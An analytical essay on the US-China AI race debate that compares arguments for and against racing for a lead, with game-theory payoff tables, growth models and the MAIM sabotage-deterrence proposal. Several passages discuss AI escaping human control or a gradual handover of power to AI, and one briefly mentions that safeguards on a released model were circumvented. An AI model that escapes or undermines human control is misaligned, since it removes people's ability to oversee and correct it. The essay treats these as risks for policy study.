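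Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later wrote an essay against safety regulation in which he called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. People have therefore used the fear of China to argue against safety rules for longer than they have used it to argue for a lead that would leave time to follow such rules.

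On policy, the two camps overlap more than their public quarrel suggests.

| Question | Anthropic and Amodei | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the lead | Time for safety work, and democratic rules for AI | Winning |
| Slowing the frontier | For it, as far as the lead allows | Against it, though companies may slow down by themselves |
| Exporting American AI | For it | For it |
| Selling the most advanced chips to China | Against it | Against it |
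| Selling China somewhat weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H200 | Against it | Open to it |
| Distillation by Chinese companies | Wants tougher penalties | Condemns it, but had imposed no sanctions by September 2026 |

The camp that wants to slow down is therefore stricter towards China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* attributes the administration's softer line to China's control of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Beijing could restrict rare earth exports again if Washington pressed too hard. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy in December 2026 as split between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and calls a middle path most likely.

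The administration has also held back an American model when it saw a specific danger. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, apparently after someone found a way around its safeguards. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the model launched on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. Later that year the White House drew up an accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to Anthropic's practice of letting outside evaluators work inside the company. So the government accepts some safety measures, but it has not agreed that the United States should give up part of its lead to make AI safer.

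### How large a lead is enough

On a trip to Washington, Qian met several people who said the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could be comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is "the larger, the better", which means no lead would ever be large enough for the United States to slow down.

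Among advocates of a long lead, Aschenbrenner speaks of two years and Anthropic of 12 to 24 months. But neither derives the number from an estimate of how long the safety work will take or proposes that the United States commit to slowing down once it has that lead.

Qian thinks the target keeps moving because Americans believe China has hidden advantages that will soon make up for its weaker models. She examines three resources that people expect to speed up China's progress.

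The first is talent. Some well-known researchers have returned from the United States to run Chinese laboratories, including Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot AI. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. This is good evidence against a mass return, but weaker evidence about researchers who train in China and never leave.

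China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that it has less per person and that industry uses nearly two-thirds of it. Neither fact shows much about whether China can power AI, because data centres need spare capacity in the right place. Her stronger argument is that electricity is of little use to AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected in 2024 that power would be the main constraint on the largest training projects, and thought China might build more generating capacity. Anthropic's figures on Huawei suggest that chips have so far mattered more.

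Qian argues that surveillance gives China less of an advantage in AI training data than many Americans assume. Companies in both countries begin by training their models on much the same public internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Developers now make more of their gains in post-training, the later stage in which a model practises particular tasks, and raw surveillance data is poorly suited to that. She cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. China's industry for producing the specialised data that post-training needs is still young.

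This shows that large national totals are a poor reason to enlarge the target, unless someone can explain how those totals would make Chinese models improve faster. It doesn't prove that China can't catch up.

Supporters of a long lead can answer Qian by fixing the target in advance:

lead needed = delay that the safety work requires + smallest lead worth keeping.

If the safety work takes 12 months and the United States insists on staying three months ahead, the country needs a 15-month lead. News about Chinese power stations would change that target only if it changed the forecast of how fast China will progress. The weakness of this calculation is that nobody can yet estimate with much confidence how long the safety work will take.

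Avi Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, offers a stronger reply in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that the United States already has a large enough lead to slow down, because its advantage in compute, about nine to one, matters more than its few months' lead in models. He uses "pacing" to mean limiting the compute that companies devote to AI research while they continue to sell and use their existing models.

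More compute speeds up research, though less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead and still be able to win it back.

Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses half of its compute for research and the United States matches that amount, China has 0.5 units left to run models and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Even if its models were no better than China's, the United States would be running far more AI in its economy and armed forces.

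Parrack adds that rushing has its own drawbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. And if China can steal a model overnight, a lead in models is of little use until American companies improve their security, which also takes time.

The reply depends on export controls that work, and a large number of AI workers may not be enough if China's are much better. But ChinaTalk also concludes that slowing down would shrink the US lead less than many people think, partly because Chinese developers would have less to copy. If this is right, a lead is still valuable for safety, but the United States does not need to widen it before starting to slow down.

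### Two ways to widen the lead

Speeding up the leader and slowing down the follower both widen the lead, but they affect safety very differently. Suppose the leader is 24 months from the safety threshold at its present speed, and the follower is eight months behind and equally fast.

| | Leader reaches the threshold | Follower reaches it | Lead at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Month 24 | Month 32 | 8 months |
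| Leader speeds up by half | Month 16 | Month 32 | 16 months |
| Follower slows by a fifth | Month 24 | Month 40 | 16 months |

Both changes double the lead to 16 months. But when the leader speeds up, the danger arrives eight months sooner, and the leader has to use the whole lead to delay it until month 32, which it could also have done at its old speed. Slowing the follower lets the leader wait until month 40.

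Speeding up does give the leader more time to study powerful models before the follower reaches the threshold. Amodei considers such study far more useful than work on early models. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The extra time helps only if the leader stops at the threshold and the follower doesn't learn so much from the leader's newer models that it arrives well before month 32.

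The argument from safety therefore favours chip controls and measures against distillation over a faster American programme. Its supporters also back measures that would speed up American development. Anthropic's plan to export more American AI would bring in revenue, and the companies would spend some of it on training stronger models. Amodei admits to a similar tension in his own company's strategy, since a leading company has more influence over how carefully the others behave but also speeds up the whole field. Qian lists recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors, among the usual proposals for widening the gap. Amodei wants Congress to set a speed limit on that process.

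## The case against racing for a lead

Opponents of racing can accept that a careful leader with time to spare is safer than a hurried one. But they think that hurrying to get that lead makes AI more dangerous along the way, and that the benefits of leading are smaller and less certain than the racers believe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from national self-interest alone, so their case is also meant for a government that cares only about its own citizens. They begin by granting the four assumptions that, in their view, make countries want to race: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would give a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or soon will be.

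### Less time for safety at every level

Suppose racing doubles the speed of AI development. Each generation of models then lasts half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work. Let t be the number of months AI spends at each level of capability, and r the safety progress that researchers make per month at that level. Their total progress before AI becomes dangerous is

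r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + r₃t₃ + …

Halving the time researchers have with each model (t) halves the total they learn, however steeply their rate of learning (r) rises. So the fact that researchers learn more from stronger models doesn't rebut this argument. A country moving at half the speed would get the same models later and have twice as long to study each one.

A country could escape this result by hurrying early and slowing down later. Suppose researchers make one unit of progress a month with weak models and five with strong ones. Spending six months at each level gives 36 units, and racing through both in three months each gives 18. Spending three months with weak models and nine with strong ones gives 48. Aschenbrenner is making this bet when he proposes using part of a lead for safety.

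Racing for a lead helps only if the country then slows down, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes it less able to do so. Much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which does little good if nobody can hold the system back. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety work.

Solving alignment would remove only one of the dangers, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. It would leave the risks of misuse, war, gradual collapse and a slow handover of power to AI systems that each do as they're told. Reducing these remaining risks requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, most of which take time however good the models are. It also requires public debate, which is harder when competitors keep their work secret.

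### A smaller prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner of a race would dominate anyone. If capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Getting fifteen levels ahead is hard when the follower can copy or steal the leader's models, or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might open such a gap quickly, but it would also make the AI more likely to escape control, and then no government would hold the advantage.

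The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the race metaphor altogether. Military AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race, because one new capability follows another. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so.

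Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks, so that running ahead pulls rivals forward. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release itself showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own four months later. If the follower speeds up as much as the leader does, the gap stays the same and both countries reach dangerous AI sooner. Epoch AI's measurements fit this pattern, since the frontier sped up in 2024 and Chinese models did not fall far behind. (China may of course have sped up for reasons of its own.)

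Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that outsiders can't easily copy. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, access to models and researchers who change jobs. But if computing power matters as much as Anthropic and Parrack believe, part of the American lead in AI rests on those same chip machines. The ease with which AI advances spread is therefore a stronger argument against rushing research than against keeping an advantage in chips.

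### What the racers' own assumptions imply

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the premises behind racing. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then describe three dangers that a racing state would have to get past in turn.

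The first is war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk:

- The rival doesn't realise what is at stake. But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
- The leader hides its progress. That is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres.
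- The rival thinks it can win. But then it must be close behind, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

If they are right, a lead long enough to leave time for safety is also long enough to provoke an attack.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it had built. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that made it. The advantage would probably be decisive only if capability jumped very fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. But a sudden jump also leaves the least time to develop methods of control.

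Even a superintelligence that stayed under human control would concentrate power within the United States. The company, project leader or officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises this point against Aschenbrenner, who wanted an American lead partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule. The point weakens the claim that a democratic lead protects against tyranny but doesn't reverse it, since a Chinese project would concentrate power in a state that already has fewer checks on its leaders.

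Someone who expects no decisive advantage can reject much of this argument. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also works, says that without a decisive advantage the race might end in an armed stand-off like the Cold War, leaving both countries worse off than when they started, even if one was ahead. Anthropic's view lies between expecting a decisive advantage and expecting such a stand-off. It thinks a lead could be worth having for years in a contest that never ends. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies less to that view, so opponents of racing must answer it mainly by pointing out that racing leaves less time for safety work.

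### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, both countries would be better off if both held back than if both raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with the payoffs below, with the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
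|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore races either way, and so does China. Each ends up with 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, believe that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each country likes mutual restraint best and races only if it fears that the other will.

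| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, a country now does best by holding back too, which gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 3. If its rival races, it still does best by racing, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

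Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three payoffs between the two tables. They lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, lower the value of racing alone because dominance is doubtful, and raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation has benefits. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because mutual restraint is now worth more than racing alone. Lowering the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 would not have been enough by itself, because each country would still have done better by racing. A government that would rather be the only one with superintelligence than have nobody build it is still in a prisoner's dilemma, however much it fears a mutual race. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he sees the contest this way.

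In a trust dilemma, a country doesn't have to be certain that its rival will hold back. With the payoffs in the table, it should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint 10 points, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work with imperfect inspections. The more both countries value mutual restraint, the less sure each has to be that the other is complying.

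Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive the payoffs from a model instead of choosing them by hand. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which is a disaster for both. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas then give three ranges, depending on how bad losing control is compared with how good it is to win safely:

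- Below about 1.6 times as bad, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9 times, each does better to pause even if the other races.

Anyone who expects losing control to lead to extinction would probably choose a figure well above 1.6. But governments' view of the danger is what counts, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that room for a pause currently seems limited.

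The size of the gap also affects the case for a truce. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call it off. Goldstein and Salib concede that racing can also make sense for a country that is already ahead, if each further step is worth more than the last, so their argument is less persuasive to an American government that believes it has a comfortable lead. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest in a close contest, so a truce may be hardest to reach when the two countries would gain the most from it.

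### Would China race anyway?

Supporters of racing reply that China would press on whatever the United States did. An example from Katzke and Futerman shows the force of this reply. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. They will build it, because they prefer a 10% risk to a 20% risk of something equally bad. They would hold back only if they thought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10%, so the case for racing depends heavily on what China intends.

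Chinese state policy gives little sign of a race towards superintelligence. In May 2026 Transformer reported that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build superintelligence would require. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, describes Chinese strategy as aimed at long-term development. Rendall and colleagues more cautiously say that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing, at least in public.

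Some Chinese company leaders are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing AGI, and Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Transformer points out that Chinese AI companies invest far less than American ones. But that could be because they lack money and chips, and they might change their plans if they had more of either.

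The evidence is also less independent than one might expect from the number of authors. The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and both papers by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on his work. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took the large number of open-weight models as a sign that no race was under way, but Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models private. The policy documents are still fairly good evidence that the Chinese state was not running a crash programme to build superintelligence as of spring 2026, but they give little indication of what it would do if superintelligence seemed close.

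The claim that "China would advance anyway" can mean that China will keep improving its AI, which is almost certain and which opponents of racing don't need to deny. It can also mean that China would race for superintelligence even if the United States did not, which is much less certain.

Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race could bring one about. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more, and each then takes the other's increase as proof that the race is real. Such talk already affects attitudes to safety. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly with military AI outweigh those of imperfect alignment. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight in order to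 dominate AI.

There is less evidence that American rhetoric changes what China does. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety in China. This is one anecdote, and China had already announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI. American rhetoric could still turn that general ambition into a contest for superintelligence, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

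If China would race regardless, the case against racing is much weaker, because American restraint could not lead to mutual restraint. The trust-dilemma table then favours racing, by 1 to 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. They add that extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance, in which case restraint could score higher than racing even if the rival races.

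How much this matters can be seen by going back to the example from Katzke and Futerman. Suppose Chinese dominance is only a quarter as bad as losing control, and a Chinese project would carry the same 10% risk of losing control as an American one. If the United States holds back, the expected harm is

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.065,

or 6.5% of the harm of a certain loss of control. That is less than the 10% from building, so the United States should now hold back. But if China is certain to build superintelligence, the figure rises to 32.5% and building is the better choice again. The sum leaves out the extra risk that comes from building in a hurry, and it assumes that an American superintelligence would prevent a Chinese one.

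### Not speeding up, slowing down alone and slowing down together

A country can refuse to race without slowing down, by letting its companies and regulators set the pace they would choose if no rival were close. This version of the case against racing is the easiest to defend. It holds if China merely keeps advancing at its present speed, because the American lead then stays the same. Chip controls are harder to argue against. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count attempts to slow a rival as part of racing, but chip controls don't reduce the time American researchers have for safety work, so the objection to them has to be that they make China more hostile.

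Rendall and colleagues propose that the United States do safety research by itself and share the results, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Slowing down alone is harder to justify. The United States would have to be able to give up part of its lead without losing first place, or fear losing control of AI so much that it would accept losing first place. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned in the second way when he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere. Few governments would agree, and neither Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nor Katzke and Futerman base their case on that reasoning. Roussel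 and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as warning that a one-sided ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a reasonable objection to slowing down alone, but it doesn't show that the United States should speed up or refuse a joint slowdown.

The trust dilemma supports a joint slowdown, which depends on each country believing that the other will comply. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China favours limits on AI because it knows it is behind and intends to cheat, while American law would keep the United States to its word (NIPP, 2026). If so, the United States would get the worst payoff in the table while believing it was getting the best. To agree to a joint slowdown, it would need a way to detect cheating in time.

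## Whether a lead brings dominance, and whether rivals would allow it

How much a country would gain by racing alone depends on what it could do with a lead of a few months. In most industries, a lead that short makes very little difference. A carmaker eight months ahead of its competitors, for example, doesn't dominate the market. People who expect AI to be different usually think it will first take over AI research, which would turn a short lead into a very large one. The leader would then use its much better AI to gain military or economic superiority.

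### From a few months to a large lead

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China when its AI becomes able to do AI research without human help, and its AI research then goes ten times as fast. When Chinese developers reach the same point eight months later, the calendar gap is still eight months, but the American systems are ahead by 80 months of progress at the old speed.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call fully autonomous AI research "intelligence recursion" and note that most leading companies are planning for it. Amodei, for example, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research.

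The gap would widen less if research soon ran short of computing power for experiments, or if the follower kept stealing the leader's models. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers theft a real possibility but adds that China might lack the chips to compete even if it had the same models. Delaney also agrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that a slight lead in capability would not bring dominance.

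The leader would still have to turn better AI into military power. Hendrycks and Khoja expect superhuman scientists and engineers to design new weapons faster than any rival could respond, and perhaps to undermine nuclear deterrence. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would find nuclear weapons hard to neutralise, because states can cut their command systems off from outside networks, and a victim left with a few dozen warheads could still retaliate. Delaney therefore distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would let the leader beat any rival, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so while suffering almost no harm. A country with only a decisive advantage might leave its rivals alone because it would suffer too much harm in subduing them.

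### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without threatening anyone, because its economy became far larger than all the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility. It describes its conclusions as tentative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this outcome.

When all economies grow at the same steady percentage, their relative sizes never change. AI and robots could break this pattern by letting a country turn output directly into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate much. If it does, a simple formula for a country's output after t years is

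Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If two economies start at 60 and 40, the smaller has reached only 100 by the time the larger has grown tenfold, to 600. The larger economy's share of the total has then risen from 60% to 86%, and it reaches 98% once that economy has grown a hundredfold. The formula can't hold forever, because it eventually implies infinite output, but it shows how a modest advantage could grow into a very large one.

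Even when two economies follow exactly the same path, a fixed delay between them matters more as growth speeds up. An essay from the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving compares this to the Tour de France, where a constant gap in time between two riders becomes a longer stretch of road when they go downhill. For a follower eight months behind, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Growth of both economies | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
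|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2% larger |
| Doubling every year | 59% larger |
| Doubling every month | 256 times as large |

Small differences in growth rates would also compound quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander gives the example of the United States growing by 150% a year and China by 100%. The ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would then increase ninefold in ten years.

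Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the rest of the world could outgrow a country with only a quarter of world output, roughly the American share. Forethought therefore argues that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to leave the others behind. It considers it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. That figure works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, since eight times a quarter is twice world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

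No country can make everything it needs, and the most advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. But suppose that ending trade cut every country's output by two thirds. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. If economies were doubling every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to get better terms.

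Forethought finds copying a much stronger objection. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. German workers might use an American model to learn how to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run.

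Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try.

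The leader could then make its position permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would stay ahead even after it had nothing left to invent and others had caught up. All this would take time and be visible to other countries, giving them more chance to react than a secret weapons programme would.

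### Slow adoption and missing steps

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first matters as much as these arguments assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the stronger economic power because it had more ordinary engineers who could use machine tools in many industries. Such changes took decades, far longer than an eight-month lead in models.

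AI's effect on the wider economy was still hard to see in spring 2026. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) found that the productivity gains investors were counting on from AI had not yet appeared in national statistics. It describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China on widespread adoption. Ding's theory implies that China has chosen the better bet, though Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

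Ding's history is a better guide to today's AI than to AI that can replace engineers. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to learn how to redesign factories around it. AI systems with an expert's skills could work out much of such a redesign, although getting machines, permits and materials would still take time.

To become dominant, the leading country has to put its AI to use faster than the follower can copy it. A country that invents quickly but adopts slowly may therefore gain little from its lead.

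Bauschard makes a related objection to Amodei's claim that a China ahead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Having a better model isn't enough by itself, because people still have to design the drones, find the minerals, make the parts, train the units and transport everything to the battlefield. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as China being able to launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that the United States could not detect, counter or recover from. To be worrying, the advantage would also have to work outside the laboratory and last beyond the next model release.

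A lead of a few months probably matters most for cyberattacks, because software needs no factories and an attacker can use it straight away. The case that an eight-month lead would matter is much weaker for drones, at least until AI can speed up manufacturing as well.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then treating it as an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. The accusation is unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk losing control of AI and could dominate the democracies even if they keep it. Bauschard's harder question, which Katzke and Futerman also raise, is whether the United States could control AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

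### How an expected shift in power can cause war

A rival may act before anyone knows whether a lead will bring dominance. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". A March 2025 FP Analytics report that Bauschard cites warned that China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

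Theorists of preventive war explain this as a commitment problem, and the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account in 1995. War is destructive, so two states can usually find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. But if one of them is about to become much stronger, it can't guarantee that it will keep to the settlement later, and the other may decide to fight while it still has a chance. Delaney applies this to AI and finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind the United States once it was dominant, because international pressure would no longer work.

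Imagine two equally strong states, with everything they might dispute over the coming decades worth 100 points. Only 10 of these points fall in the years before the leader's AI matures. A war today would give each state an even chance of winning everything and would cost each of them 20 points, so to the follower it is worth

0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30.

If the follower waits and the leader becomes dominant, the leader can take everything from then on. Even if the leader offers all 10 early points to keep the peace, the follower gets only 10 in total, so it does better to attack.

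Both states would prefer a permanent 60-40 split to war, which is worth only 30 to each. But nothing would stop a dominant leader from taking the follower's 40 points later, so the follower attacks, even though both states are rational and well informed.

Now suppose the follower isn't sure that the lead will bring dominance and puts the chance at q. If it doesn't, the two states remain equals and the follower gets 50. Waiting is then worth

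10q + 50(1 − q) = 50 − 40q,

which is less than the 30 points from war only if q is above one half. Whether there is a war therefore depends on what the follower believes about the arguments over recursion, growth and diffusion.

Nuclear weapons change the result by making war more costly. If war costs each side 45 points instead of 20, it is worth only 5 to the follower, which never attacks. It may still try sabotage, however. Suppose sabotage costs the follower 5 points and always stops the leader's project, but has a chance e of escalating into nuclear war. It is then worth

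45(1 − e) + 5e = 45 − 40e.

Sabotage is better for the follower than waiting if the chance of being dominated (q) is more than 12.5 percentage points higher than the chance of escalation (e). For instance, a follower that sees a 50% chance of being dominated and a 20% chance of escalation gets 37 points from sabotage and 30 from waiting. A state that would never start a nuclear war may therefore knowingly take a 20% risk of one.

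### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed to turn this temptation into a system of deterrence. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works in four steps:

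1. States spy on each other's AI projects to find out whether a rival is close to a superintelligence that it alone would control.
2. They treat such a project as a threat to their survival whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the rival can dominate them, and if the rival loses control, the AI endangers everyone.
3. They threaten to sabotage the project, starting with limited interference and making clear that worse will follow.
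4. The leader expects its bid for dominance to fail and holds back.

In a September 2025 defence of the scheme, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can carry out the threat. The most advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide and a supply chain that powerful states could interrupt, and most laboratories have poor security. Protecting all this would take so much time and effort that a racing company would lose ground.

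Under MAIM, rivals stop the dangerous project before it is finished, so the threat can work even if nobody finds out who sabotaged it. Mutual assured destruction relies instead on a state holding back from attacking because the victim would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison isn't reassuring, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them.

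Delaney separates the prediction that great powers will behave like this anyway from the recommendation that governments make the arrangement more stable. Governments would do this by agreeing on a ladder of responses, discussing red lines, letting each other see what they are doing, and not protecting their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would prevent a bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification.

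If the prediction is right, a rival might well intervene before the leader could use a two-year lead for safety work, as Katzke and Futerman warn. An eight-month lead in ordinary models would not necessarily provoke a rival, but using that lead to start fully autonomous AI research would. The leader would gain time for safety work by going slowly, with its rival close behind and able to monitor it.

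A follower that has fallen too far behind to catch up has the most reason to attack. Delaney observes that Russia may be more willing than China to sabotage American projects because it can't compete in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja fear that such a country might even prefer preventive war. Chip controls that left China far behind would put it in a position more like Russia's, which is a drawback of the plan to slow the follower.

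Delaney puts the chance that the prediction comes true at about 25%, the product of three estimates. The first is a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does expect this, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down.

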